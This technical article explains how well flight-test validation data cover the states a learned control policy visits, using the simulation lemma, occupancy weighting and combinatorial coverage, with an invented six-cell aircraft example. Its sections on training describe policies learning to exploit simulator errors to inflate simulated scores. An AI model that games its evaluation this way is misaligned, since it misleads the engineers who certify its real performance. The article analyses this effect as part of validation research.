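# Measuring how well validation data covers the states a trained policy visits

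## What does it mean for validation data to cover the states a policy visits?

A simulator is a computer program that predicts how a physical system will behave. Engineers use simulators to design aircraft and vehicles, to train the software that steers them, and to test that software in conditions too dangerous or expensive to create for real. Before relying on a simulator, they have to compare its predictions with real measurements. Measurements can never cover every condition, so the comparison supports firm conclusions about some conditions and only inferences about the rest.

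A learned controller makes this harder, because its actions determine which conditions it meets. A controller that has learned to turn tightly will spend much of its time in steep turns. If the engineers took most of their measurements in gentle flight, a close match between simulator and measurements is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate in those turns. Coverage is the degree to which real measurements exist in or near the situations the controller gets into.

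The question matters in military testing because a simulation needs accreditation before its results can be used. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) defines accreditation as the official certification that a model or simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. It defines validation, which comes first, as determining how accurately the simulation represents the real world for that intended use. Under these definitions, a simulator can be valid only for a particular use, so one that is good enough for one controller may not be good enough for another.

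### States, actions and policies

A state is the situation of the system at one moment, usually written as a list of numbers such as position, speed and fuel. An action is what the system does next, such as moving a control surface by two degrees. A policy π is a rule for picking an action based on the state, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A simulator replaces P with an estimate, P̂(s′ | s, a). *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses this notation, which is standard in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a policy improves by trial and error.

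The notation assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. If ice on the wing matters but the state leaves it out, two moments with the same recorded state can turn out quite differently, and a measurement from one is poor evidence about the other. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) avoids this assumption by replacing the state with the whole history of a run up to that point. But a full history almost never repeats, so real measurements almost never come from exactly the same one, and anyone counting coverage has to group histories more coarsely.

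Run a policy many times, note the state at each step, and the result is its visited-state distribution: the share of its time that it spends in each state, or in each state and action together. Researchers also call this occupancy, and they define it in several ways that do not always agree. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) uses the long-run frequency of each state and action. Dann and colleagues use a discounted version,

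d_π(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{(sₜ, aₜ) = (s, a)} ],

in which the indicator 1{…} equals one when the system is in state s taking action a at step t, and zero otherwise. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the weight of later steps. With γ = 0.99, a visit at step 100 counts for about 0.37 of a visit at the start. That suits some theory. For a test engineer who cares about landings, which come last, it is a poor choice.

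The share of visits a state receives can also differ from the share of time the policy spends there. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people choose routes and activities, notes that occupancy counted at decision points measures visits, and that it measures time only if each visit is weighted by its duration. For example, if a controller decides once a second in cruise and ten times a second in a hard manoeuvre, and spends equal time in each, about 91% of its visits fall in the manoeuvre. The two shares are equal when decisions come at equal intervals, which the running example below assumes.

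Another, less obvious choice is whether to count the states the policy visits in reality or in a simulator. The distribution that matters is the one the policy would produce in reality, but nobody can observe it before live tests (tests with the real system), so analysts run the policy in the simulator and count states there. If the simulator models the effects of a gust incorrectly, its estimate of how often the policy reaches the states that follow a gust will also be wrong.

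### Simulator error, validation data and the envelope

For a given state and action, simulator error is the difference between what the simulator predicts will happen next and what happens in reality. Ahmed and Khalil measure it by total variation distance, which is the largest gap, over all possible events, between the probabilities that P and P̂ assign to the same event. The distance is 0 when the two agree completely and 1 when they have no outcome in common. For a smooth quantity such as airspeed, the average error in metres per second may be a more natural measure.

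Validation data are real measurements that engineers compare with the simulator's output. They are one kind of referent, the US Department of Defense (DoD) term for a body of knowledge about the thing being modelled. The DoD's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) ranks referents by quality from 1 to 9, with expert judgement at the bottom, live system tests at 8 and real operational data at the top. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) forbids validating a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it.

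The term "validation data" causes confusion because machine learning uses it differently. There, a "validation set" is data that developers hold back from training and use to tune the model. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the testing of AI-enabled systems, follows that usage. Its "validation dataset" comes from the same population as the training data and helps developers choose the model's architecture and its hyperparameters, the settings that control learning. Such a set can be large, varied and free of errors even if nobody has ever compared the simulator with real measurements. The two defence manuals took effect on the same day, and a programme that has to comply with both may well hold two different datasets under nearly the same name.

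The operational envelope is the range of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to operate. The car industry and civil aviation usually call it the operational design domain. An envelope typically lists ranges of conditions such as altitude, wind speed and terrain.

In probability theory, the support of a distribution is the set of states to which it gives positive probability. If the test range has no hills, hillside states lie outside the support of the validation data, and no number of extra runs on that range would produce a measurement there. A state inside the support can also have no data, because the engineers took few measurements, but more testing of the same sort would eventually fill that gap. The two kinds of gap look the same in the finished data set, and only the test plan can show which is which.

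### Three questions that people run together

"Do the data cover the system?" can mean at least three things.

Envelope coverage is the extent to which the validation data span the operational envelope. Atamturktur, Egeberg and colleagues (2015) note in *Defining coverage of an operational domain using a modified nearest-neighbor metric* that good agreement at a handful of tested settings does not guarantee good agreement across the whole domain. Their metric penalises extrapolation, so it favours experiments near the edges of the domain along with some inside it. It can also give more weight to the dimensions that affect the model's output most. The defence guidebook recommends a "scope coverage" score between 0 and 1, the product of a volume measure and a density measure. The score comes from the framework described in *Model validation levels* (Stafford, Provost and Jones, 2025). Both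 measures use the intended use as the reference region, and neither, as originally presented, takes a policy as an input.

Visited-state coverage is how well the validation data span the states that a particular policy visits. Experiments concentrated near the edges of the envelope could score well on envelope coverage but provide little data in the middle, where the policy may spend most of its time.

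Sampling is proportional if the validation data contain each state about as often as the policy visits it. A plain average over the data is meaningful for the policy only if this holds. Sampling states in the wrong proportions is less serious than missing them entirely, because an analyst can correct the proportions by reweighting the measurements that exist.

An invented example shows how the three can differ. A delivery vehicle has an envelope of three surfaces: tarmac, gravel and sand. Its policy spends 90% of its time on tarmac and 10% on gravel, and never drives on sand. Suppose engineers take 100 measurements on each surface. The data cover the whole envelope and both visited surfaces, but the proportions are badly off because a third of the measurements are on sand. Suppose instead that they take 180 on tarmac and 20 on gravel. Now the proportions match the policy exactly and both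 visited surfaces have data, but envelope coverage fails because there are no measurements on sand. If they take 20 on tarmac and 180 on gravel, only visited-state coverage holds.

Data can span the envelope and still miss states that the policy visits, because real envelopes are coarser than real states. If both used the same list of states and the policy stayed inside the envelope, data in every state would include data in every visited state. But suppose the vehicle's state also records whether its wheels grip or slide, and the policy slides through corners on gravel. If the test drivers kept the wheels gripping in all 300 runs, every surface in the envelope has its 100 measurements, but none bears directly on sliding over gravel. The envelope omits sliding because it lists only surroundings, while sliding comes from how the vehicle drives. A check on proportions can miss the same problem.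 For example, 180 runs on tarmac and 20 on gravel, all with gripping wheels, could match the policy's proportions for each surface and still contain no slides.

Dann and colleagues give an example of this. Their agent has to cross a flat area from left to right through a small gap in a wall, and a strong wind pushes it downwards in front of the gap and inside it. They first collected data with a random policy, started from points spread uniformly over the whole area. These data did not adequately cover the gap, which every successful policy must pass through, even though the plan was sensible by the standards of envelope coverage. As a result, the first simulator predicted the wind there badly. It reproduced the wind only after several rounds of collecting extra data where the estimated error was high. Dann and colleagues used the data to build a simulator rather than validate one, but a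 validation set with the same spread would also have covered the gap inadequately.

Proportional sampling can still miss rare states when the sample is small. Suppose engineers could draw 200 measurements exactly as the policy visits states, and the policy spends a thousandth of its time in one dangerous state. The chance that all 200 draws miss that state is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, even though it is within the sampling distribution's support.

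### Why retraining changes the answer

Envelope coverage depends only on the envelope and the data. Visited-state coverage and proportional sampling also depend on the policy, so they can change even when the simulator and all the measurements stay the same. For example, if developers retrain the policy to finish the vehicle's rounds faster, the vehicle may start to slide where it used to brake, and the same validation data would no longer cover what it does. Retraining doesn't change envelope coverage, which is surely part of its appeal to an accreditation authority that would like to assess coverage only once.

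Ahmed and Khalil measured this effect. They had the language model GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo over chat in an attempt to build desk lamps, then used the records to build a simulation of the city. They ran the same model in the simulation five times with a one-page hint about where to buy parts and five times without it. Of the simulator's log entries that named a business, 75.1% with the hint named only businesses from the real attempt, compared with 67.3% without it. The other entries named at least one business that the simulator had no real observations of. The hint raised the figure by almost eight points without any retraining. Ten runs is a small sample, and Ahmed and Khalil warn that both percentages overstate coverage, because they count mentions instead of decisions and because some details of the 23 observed businesses were guesses.

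Retraining a policy inside a simulator is worse for coverage than changing its behaviour at random. Dann and colleagues explain that a policy trained to maximise its simulated score will tend to find and exploit simulator errors that raise the score. These errors last longest where there are no real data to reveal them, so training can push a policy towards poorly covered states without anybody intending it.

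Their experiments fit this account. They trained new policies only in learned simulators, then tested them in the target environment, a physics simulation standing in for reality. The new policies failed to reach meaningful performance in three of four tasks when the simulator's data came from a policy that pursued reward in the ordinary way, but came close to the best possible score in all four when data collection targeted the simulator's own errors. The researchers also fitted the two simulators to their data differently, so coverage may explain only part of the gap.

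A figure for visited-state coverage therefore needs a label that identifies the data set, the policy version and the missions. Recomputing it after retraining takes fairly little effort, because the new visits come from simulator runs and the old measurements can be reused. Taking new measurements to fill gaps in coverage takes more effort.

### The running example

The rest of the discussion uses one small example with invented numbers. The state of an uncrewed aircraft consists of its speed, which is slow, medium or fast, and its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), which is low or high. That makes six cells, which together form the operational envelope. Engineers have 200 live points, which are real measurements from flight tests, each paired with the simulator's prediction for the same moment.

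| Cell | Speed | Angle of attack | Live points | Share of the policy's visits | Mean simulator error (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | slow | low | 60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| B | medium | low | 80 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| C | fast | low | 40 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| D | slow | high | 16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| E | medium | high | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| F | fast | high | 0 | 0.15 | unknown |
| Total | | | 200 | 1.00 | |

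The example leaves out actions, so each cell combines every action the aircraft might take there, although simulator error also depends on the action. It also treats the shares of visits as known, when in practice they would come from simulator runs that have errors of their own.

The pattern is fairly realistic, because at a high angle of attack the airflow starts to separate from the wing, which is hard to simulate and risky to test. *Validation and Update of Aerodynamic Database at Extreme Flight Regimes* describes validating aerodynamic data as more complicated near the edges of the flight envelope, and lists the accuracy of flow-angle measurements at higher angles of attack as one of the problems. Real data from cells D and E would therefore be scarce and less accurate, and a few points might actually belong in a neighbouring cell.

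Envelope coverage is five cells out of six, with only cell F uncovered. Visited-state coverage also fails at cell F, because the policy makes 0.15 of its visits there. In almost every cell, the share of live points is far from the share of visits. Cell A has 60 live points and 0.05 of the visits, while cell E has 4 live points and 0.25 of the visits.

The simplest summary of the simulator's accuracy is the plain average over the live points:

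(60 × 0.02 + 80 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.03 + 16 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.20) / 200 = 6.4 / 200 = 0.032.

The average of 0.032 is the expected error at a live point picked at random. Of the 200 live points, 180 come from flight at a low angle of attack, but 0.60 of the policy's visits are at a high angle. Cell F has no live points, so the average would be 0.032 whether the simulator were perfect there or wrong every time.

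## How does simulator error in visited states become error in predicted performance?

The average error of 0.032 in the running example is for single steps, but a test authority usually wants to know about whole runs, such as how often the aircraft completes its mission. A small error at one step puts the simulated aircraft in a slightly wrong state, the next prediction starts from there, and after enough steps the simulated run may no longer resemble the real one. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on how far predicted performance can drift from real performance as these errors build up.

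### Measuring the error of one step

To measure the simulator's error over one step, an analyst takes a state and action recorded from the real system, resets the simulator to that state, applies the same action, and compares the simulator's next state with the recorded one. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) generates simulated next states this way, but uses them to improve training, not for validation. If the simulator has random elements, the paper repeats the step several times from the same starting point. Every comparison begins in a real state, so a simulator error at step 5 doesn't affect the comparison at step 6.

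The recording has to contain everything the simulator needs to start. In MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, that means the robot's joint positions and velocities, which the controller receives as input anyway. This is harder for an aircraft, because its motion also depends on the airflow around the wing, which flight recorders don't fully capture. Analysts then have to guess the missing values, and a bad guess produces errors that look just like simulator error.

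The simulator also has to be able to start from any state. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) distinguishes simulators that users can query at any state from black-box simulators, which only run whole policies. With a black box, analysts can compare complete runs but not single steps. For their simulated Cairo, Ahmed and Khalil compared real and simulated rates of setbacks, such as a shop lacking the item a worker asked for, instead of estimating one-step errors. The 90% intervals for the two rates overlapped for six of eight kinds of setback. This check is weaker than comparing single steps, because errors can cancel out and leave the overall rate correct.

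Total variation distance, the measure of error used in the lemma, is hard to estimate from such comparisons. Suppose a gust pushes the aircraft left or right with equal chance, both in reality and in the simulator. The distance is 0, yet a simulated outcome will differ from the recorded one half the time. Counting mismatches therefore tends to overstate the distance. The distance can also be too strict for continuous quantities. If the real airspeed is always 200.00 metres per second and the simulated one is always 200.01, the two have no outcome in common and the distance is 1. Analysts can group outcomes into cells or use a measure that accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. For continuous states, Dann and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The errors in the running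 example are total variation distances.

### From one step to a whole run

The original simulation lemma comes from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which presents an algorithm that explores an unknown environment, builds a model of it and finds a good policy. The lemma shows that if the model's transition probabilities and rewards are close enough to the true ones in every state, any policy earns nearly the same discounted return in the model as in the environment. This requirement is strict, because the permitted error shrinks at least quadratically as the number of states or the length of the run grows.

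Kearns and Singh met this condition by modelling only "known" states, which their algorithm had visited often enough to estimate well. They redirected every transition out of the known region to a dead end with no reward, so a policy's estimated performance includes no reward after it leaves that region.

Later versions use the simulator's average closeness over the states the policy visits, instead of its closeness in every state. Ahmed and Khalil prove one such version for a run of H steps that ends in a score. With the score scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the proof goes as follows.

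1. Start a real run and a simulated run in the same state.
2. As long as the two runs agree, let the policy pick the same action in both.
3. Draw the two next states jointly, so that they coincide as often as the two distributions allow. They then differ with probability exactly ε(s, a), the total variation distance for that state and action.
4. The runs first separate at step t only if they have agreed until then and now differ. The chance of this is at most the expected error at step t.
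5. Add these chances over all H steps. The sum is an upper limit on the chance that the runs ever separate.
6. Runs that never separate get the same score. Runs that do separate get scores that differ by at most 1.

This gives

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ Σₜ E[ε(sₜ, aₜ)], with t running from 0 to H − 1,

where J(π) is the policy's expected score in reality and Ĵ(π) its expected score in the simulator. Nobody has to run the two side by side, since the pairing exists only in the proof. Grouping the sum by state gives H times the average error per visit, so each state's error counts in proportion to how often the policy meets it.

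Suppose a mission in the running example has 10 decision steps. An average error of 0.032 allows a gap of up to 10 × 0.032 = 0.32. But 0.032 is an average over the live points, and the lemma needs an average over the policy's visits. Weighting each cell's error by its share of visits gives

0.05 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.03 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.080,

even with the unknown error in cell F counted as zero. That allows a gap of up to 0.80. If the simulator predicts that the aircraft completes 95% of its missions, the first figure would guarantee a real success rate of at least 63%, and the second guarantees only 15%.

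The discounted form applies when a policy collects rewards along the way. Let V(s) be the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s in reality, V̂(s) the same sum in the simulator, and R_max the largest reward at one step. Each value equals the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Dann and colleagues subtract one equation from the other, which cancels the reward, and then add and subtract the simulator's value of the real next state. Two terms remain. One is the same gap a step later, and the other is the damage from a single wrong step,

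e(s, a) = E[V̂(s′) when s′ comes from P] − E[V̂(s′) when s′ comes from P̂].

Substituting the equation into itself again and again turns the whole gap into a sum of these one-step terms:

V_π − V̂_π = γ Σ d_π(s, a) · e(s, a),

where d_π is the discounted occupancy defined earlier. No value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ), so e(s, a) is at most that amount times ε(s, a), and

|V_π − V̂_π| ≤ γ R_max/(1 − γ) · Σ d_π(s, a) · ε(s, a).

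The occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter, so the limit grows with the square of that number. As a share of the largest possible value, the limit is γ/(1 − γ) times the average error per visit. With γ = 0.9, errors of 0.032 and 0.080 allow gaps of 29% and 72%, close to the ten-step figures. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.032 allows a gap of 317%, which is larger than any possible gap, so the limit is uninformative. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason some methods run a learned simulator for fewer than about ten steps at a time.

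### Why the bound is loose

A limit of 317% is too high, because the error can't exceed 100% of the largest possible value. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) show that the standard proof adds more misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. They instead track how much the real and simulated distributions overlap. If the error is at most ε in every state, at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of the probability still overlaps after t steps. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.032, this cuts the limit from 317% to 76% of the largest possible value. They also construct a pair of environments that reaches their limit exactly, so it can't be lowered without further assumptions.

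Their improvement requires a cap on the error in every state, but validation data usually give averages, which are not enough. Suppose the simulator is always wrong in one state and perfect everywhere else, and 32% of ten-step runs pass through that state once. The average error per visit is 0.032. If each of those runs succeeds in the simulator and fails in reality, the gap between predicted and actual success rates is 0.32, ten times the average error.

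In practice, most of the slack in the lemma's bound probably comes from errors that do little harm. The lemma counts the full score as error for every separation, even if the policy corrects the deviation a second later. Dann and colleagues give the example of a scene with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the next image badly but still predicts every policy's performance perfectly.

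The exact sum of one-step terms avoids this, because e(s, a) is zero when an error doesn't change the value of what follows. This term is also easier to measure than total variation distance, because one real next state gives an unbiased estimate of it if the analyst can compute V̂. Positive and negative terms can cancel in the sum, which is appropriate for predicting the average score.

### Real visits or simulated visits?

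Both derivations weight errors by real visits, but before live tests analysts have only simulated visits. The lemma still holds with simulated visits, even though they come from the simulator being evaluated. The two runs are in the same states until they separate, so step 4 of the proof works with either kind of visit.

In lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson gives a discounted counterpart, an exact identity that weights errors by simulated visits. The drawback is that it values the next states with the real value function, V, instead of the simulator's.

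The bound can use simulated visits because a simulator can only miss a state the real aircraft reaches by making an error somewhere before it. Suppose the real aircraft stalls in one of every five steps that begin in cell E, and the simulated aircraft never stalls. The simulator never visits the stalled state, but it does visit cell E, so the bound includes its error of 0.20 there. The engineers could still miss that error when they measure it, because cell E has only four live points and the chance that none of them contains a stall is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In that case they would see no error in cell E and no simulated visits to a stalled state, so the calculation would not show that the simulator was missing stalls.

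*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* presents another version, "Simulation Lemma II", which averages the simulator's error over the visits of the policy that collected the data and adds a second term for how differently the new policy acts. This version suits a small update to a controller that is already flying, but it suits a test campaign less well because test pilots don't follow a policy with known action probabilities.

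| Version of the lemma | Visits used as weights | What stays unknown before live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Finite run, as Ahmed and Khalil state it | Real | How often the policy reaches each state |
| Finite run, same proof with the other run's visits | Simulated | The error in visited states that lack measurements, including states that never occur in reality |
| Discounted, Dann and colleagues | Real | How often the policy reaches each state |
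| Discounted, Jamieson | Simulated | The real value of the states that follow |
| Data-based, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* | Those of the data-collecting policy | How far the new policy's behaviour departs from it |

All five need the one-step error wherever their weights are positive, so changing the weights does nothing for states without data.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does not use simulated visits. It reweights real runs of an older policy that is already operating safely, according to how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. This gives an upper limit on the new policy's real cost, at a chosen level of confidence, however inaccurate the simulator is. The method requires a safe older policy whose action probabilities are known. The two policies must also behave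 fairly similarly, because the weights multiply from step to step.

### Why training leads policies into badly modelled states

The lemma applies to a given policy, but training selects for a high simulated score and so favours policies whose simulated scores are too high. Suppose ten policies would all score 0.5 in reality, and each simulated score is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal chance. The expected error for each policy is zero, but the chance that at least one score is too high is 99.9%, and a developer who picks the top score will then pick an overrated policy. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this simulation optimization bias, and shows that it arises even when the errors in the simulator's physical parameters are unbiased.

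Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the simulator can perform worse in reality than the policy that is best there, by up to twice the limit on the value gap. The factor of two arises because the simulator may overestimate the first policy's value and underestimate the second's. This guarantee therefore requires small simulator errors in the states that either policy visits, even though the policy that is best in reality is unknown.

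Selection does the most harm where data are scarce, because simulator errors last longest there. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that a policy learning inside a model can't correct its mistakes by trial and error as it would in the real environment.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), researchers rebuilt a learned simulator of a four-legged robot from 10,000 rows of recorded walking, none of which contained a fall. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on recordings held back from training. At most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes in these simulators ended in a fall, but the policies trained in them fell in all 80 test episodes outside the learned simulator. These policies' imagined states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original authors' policy. Only 12.8% of the velocity commands used in policy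 training were near any of the 21 commands in the recordings.

Measuring accuracy on held-back recordings couldn't have revealed this problem, because those recordings also contained no falls. Rebuilding the simulator with five prediction heads instead of one didn't fix it. The new simulator predicted a fall in every imagined episode by about step 17. One policy trained in it stood still, and another fell every time.

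*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, suggests restricting the policy instead. Its low-fidelity simulator is reasonably accurate for moderate swimming motions but unreliable where the water forms complicated eddies. The researchers let the policy adjust only a handful of gait parameters, so the simulator only had to be accurate for the motions those parameters could produce. The resulting policy worked on the real fish, but they didn't test an unrestricted policy on it, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy worked because of the restriction.

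### Fitting a simulator against its worst policy

Dann and colleagues build the search for exploitable errors into the making of the simulator. Their objective is

min over P̂ of max over π of |V_π(P) − V_π(P̂)|,

which means choosing the simulator whose largest performance gap, over all policies of interest, is as small as possible. A simulator with a low average prediction error can do badly by this standard if a single bad transition is one that a policy can learn to repeat.

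Searching over all policies takes a lot of computation, so Dann and colleagues also prove a version based on data. It needs a coverage constant κ, chosen so that no policy of interest visits any state-action pair more than κ times as often as it appears in the data. The performance gap is then at most κ times a limit calculated from the average error on the data. In the running example, the policy visits cell E 12.5 times as often as the live points sample it, so κ would have to be at least 12.5. Cell F has no live points, so no finite κ exists, and they state that the guarantee is void in such a case.

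Their remedy is to collect data where the simulator is wrong. They define a second learning problem with the same states, actions and real transitions, but with the simulator's one-step error as the reward. A policy trained on this problem learns to reach states and actions where the simulator's error is large. If the simulator's value function is smooth enough, no policy's performance gap can exceed a constant times the most error that any policy can collect.

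The narrow-passage experiment described earlier illustrates the mechanism, with the first rounds of extra sampling concentrated on the windy area in front of the gap. The numerical results come from five other control tasks, where the initial data under-represented sensitive situations such as ground contact and joints at their limits. The new method reduced prediction error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with a standard simulator.

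Part of that gain must come from the extra data, because the standard simulator had only the biased initial set. In the pendulum task, which had the largest gain, error in the sensitive situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The "real" environments were also simulations that could produce a transition from any chosen state, whereas a flight-test team can't place an aircraft in an arbitrary state, especially a dangerous one.

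### Separating coverage error from the rest

Ahmed and Khalil divide the one-step error in their bound into three parts. One is bias, the simulator's departure from the facts it was given. A language model simulates the shops and workers of Cairo in their study, and it can contradict those facts. More real observations wouldn't reduce this bias, but auditing the logs can reveal it.

Estimation error concerns situations that the workers observed too few times to estimate precisely. Technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 real cases, so the 90% interval for the true rate runs from 0.27 to 0.85. Ahmed and Khalil calculate that narrowing it to plus or minus 0.1 would take about 65 cases, or 13 projects like theirs. They look for this kind of error by comparing simulated rates with real ones, and the comparison revealed a mistake that no audit could have flagged. The simulated wiring technicians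 kept all 20 of their promised times, because the file of facts described only one technician as ever running late.

Coverage error concerns situations that the workers never observed, such as a shop whose stock the researchers drew from a plausible range. Only new observations reduce it, and Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that none of their checks measures it. Its size depends on the policy. Businesses the workers had never dealt with appeared more often in the logs of a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, than in those of GPT-6.1 Sol, so more of Claude Opus 5.5's score probably depends on guesses. Training an agent in the simulation would have a similar effect, and Ahmed and Khalil conclude that the simulator would then need new real attempts as the policy changes.

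Their bound gives no number for Cairo without estimates of the one-step errors. The running example has these estimates for five of its six cells, which together contribute 0.80 to the ten-step limit. The sixth, cell F, has 0.15 of the visits and no error estimate, so it adds between 0 and 1.5.

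## How much of what the policy visits has been tested, counted by situation?

The gap in the running example is easy to see because there are only six cells and cell F has no live points. On a real system, engineers first have to define the cells. The most direct method is to list the factors that matter, divide each one into classes, and count the combinations of classes that appear in the data.

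### Situation coverage

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that at least one test has run. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, argue that robot testers should also count the situations in the outside world that their tests cover. If a delivery robot's software has separate branches for dry, wet and icy weather, tests in all three would run every branch but wouldn't reveal that the robot has no sensible plan for snow.

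They illustrate this with a driverless car in a simulated road network. The number of possible road layouts is practically infinite, so they round the direction of every road at a junction to north, south, east or west. A junction's shape is the set of directions that have a road, which gives 15 possible shapes. They sort other road users into four kinds: cars, bicycles, heavy goods vehicles and pedestrians. If the car has to meet every shape and every kind of road user at least once, there are 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover. If it has to meet every kind at every shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60. Situation coverage is the share of these items that the tests have covered.

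Testers can mark a situation as covered before a run or during it. If a map includes a T-junction and a lorry, they might mark "lorry at a T-junction" as covered in advance, although the car may never meet the lorry there. Alexander and colleagues consider counting during the run more powerful. For validation data it is the only sensible choice, because a flight plan that calls for fast flight at a high angle of attack adds no data to cell F if the pilot backs off before getting there.

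Counting boxes assumes that the situations within a box are alike, an assumption Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis. They describe a car that misjudges how long a lorry takes to clear a junction. The fault might appear only if the lorry comes from the north and the car from the east, and a tester could tick all 60 boxes without running that case. They suggest testing each box several times with random variation. For validation data, the equivalent assumption is that simulator error is about the same throughout a cell.

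In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) applied the method to a drone that surveys a simulated mine. They chose five yes-or-no factors: whether the drone has to turn a corner, whether there is an obstacle, whether it passes near a wall, whether the mine is lit, and whether a person is present. That makes 2⁵ = 32 situations. Their full description of the mine also lists dust, airflow, methane and much else, and would produce thousands of situations. The tests detected all three faults the researchers had planted, but the researchers didn't compare these tests with tests chosen another way.

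### Counting combinations

With many factors, testers can rarely tick a box for every full combination, so they often count smaller ones. A t-way combination fixes the values of t factors and ignores the rest. "Fast" is a one-way combination, and "fast, with a high angle of attack" is a two-way combination. The t-way combinatorial coverage of a data set D is

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in D, Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones, and the bars count the members of a set. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, work through a data set of four animals with three yes-or-no style features: hair, live birth, and whether the animal lives in the ocean or the woods. Three pairs of features with four value combinations each make 12 two-way combinations. The four animals contain 10 of them, so the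 coverage is 0.83. The data have no hairy animal that lays eggs and no egg-layer in the ocean.

Software testers accept small values of t, the number of factors tested in combination, because most software faults depend on only two, three or four factors at once. Nobody has shown that the same holds for errors in physical simulators. The choice of t can matter a good deal. With three two-valued factors, four well-chosen tests cover all 12 pairs of values but only four of the eight full combinations.

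CCᵗ also has the wrong denominator for judging a particular policy. It counts every valid combination, including ones the policy never meets. The delivery vehicle described earlier never drives on sand, so a lack of data on sand lowers its coverage without affecting anything it does. Set-difference combinatorial coverage compares two data sets with each other instead. If V holds the states that the policy visits and L holds the live validation data, then

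SDCCᵗ(V, L) = |Vᵗ \ Lᵗ| / |Vᵗ|,

where Vᵗ \ Lᵗ is the set of combinations that appear in V but not in L. The result is 0 if the validation data contain every combination the policy visits, and 1 if they contain none. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use this measure to compare training data with test data, but nothing in the definition depends on that use.

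The order of the two sets matters. SDCCᵗ(L, V) is the share of validated combinations that the policy never visits, and a high value means only that some of the testing was unnecessary for this policy.

### The running example, counted four ways

One-way coverage of the running example is complete because all three speeds and both angles of attack appear in the 200 live points. A report that listed the factors one by one would therefore show no gap. Two-way coverage is 5/6, or 83%, because cell F is empty. This is the same as the envelope coverage worked out earlier. The policy visits all six cells, so the set difference SDCC²(V, L) is 1/6, or 17%.

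These figures give every cell the same weight. To measure how much of the policy's time has data behind it, an analyst can add up the visits in cells that have at least m live points:

C(m) = Σ d(c), over all cells c with n(c) ≥ m,

where d(c) is the cell's share of visits and n(c) its number of live points.

| Minimum live points, m | Cells that qualify | Share of cells | Share of visits, C(m) |
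|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to E | 83% | 85% |
| 10 | A to D | 67% | 60% |
| 20 | A to C | 50% | 40% |
| 59 | A and B | 33% | 20% |

As m rises, the share of visits falls faster than the share of cells, because this policy spends most of its time where the engineers tested least. The two shares are nearly the same at m = 1, so an authority that saw only that row might think the weighting hardly mattered.

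The right minimum, m, depends on how rare an event the engineers need to detect. With ten live points, there is an 11% chance of missing the stall described earlier, which happens in one step out of five. For an event that happens in one step out of 20, the chance is 60%, and it takes 59 points to bring it below 5%. Combinatorial coverage usually sets m = 1, so it records only whether a combination appears. Some work also counts how often each combination appears, but Lanus and Freeman describe it as preliminary.

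Splitting the cells by action can lower the figures further. Suppose all 16 live points in cell D come from gentle control movements, but the policy makes only sharp ones there. Splitting each cell into gentle and sharp movements would put D's 0.20 of the visits in a cell with no data, and C(1) would fall from 85% to 65%.

### Criteria designed for learned policies

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 studies, describes a set of coverage measures for reinforcement learning that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024. State boundary coverage measures whether tests reach the edges of the state space. K-multisection state coverage divides the space into equal sections and counts those that the tests reach. Two more criteria apply these measures to actions. State-action coverage counts distinct pairs of state and action. Optimized state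 coverage counts combinations of values across one, two or more dimensions of the state, much like t-way coverage.

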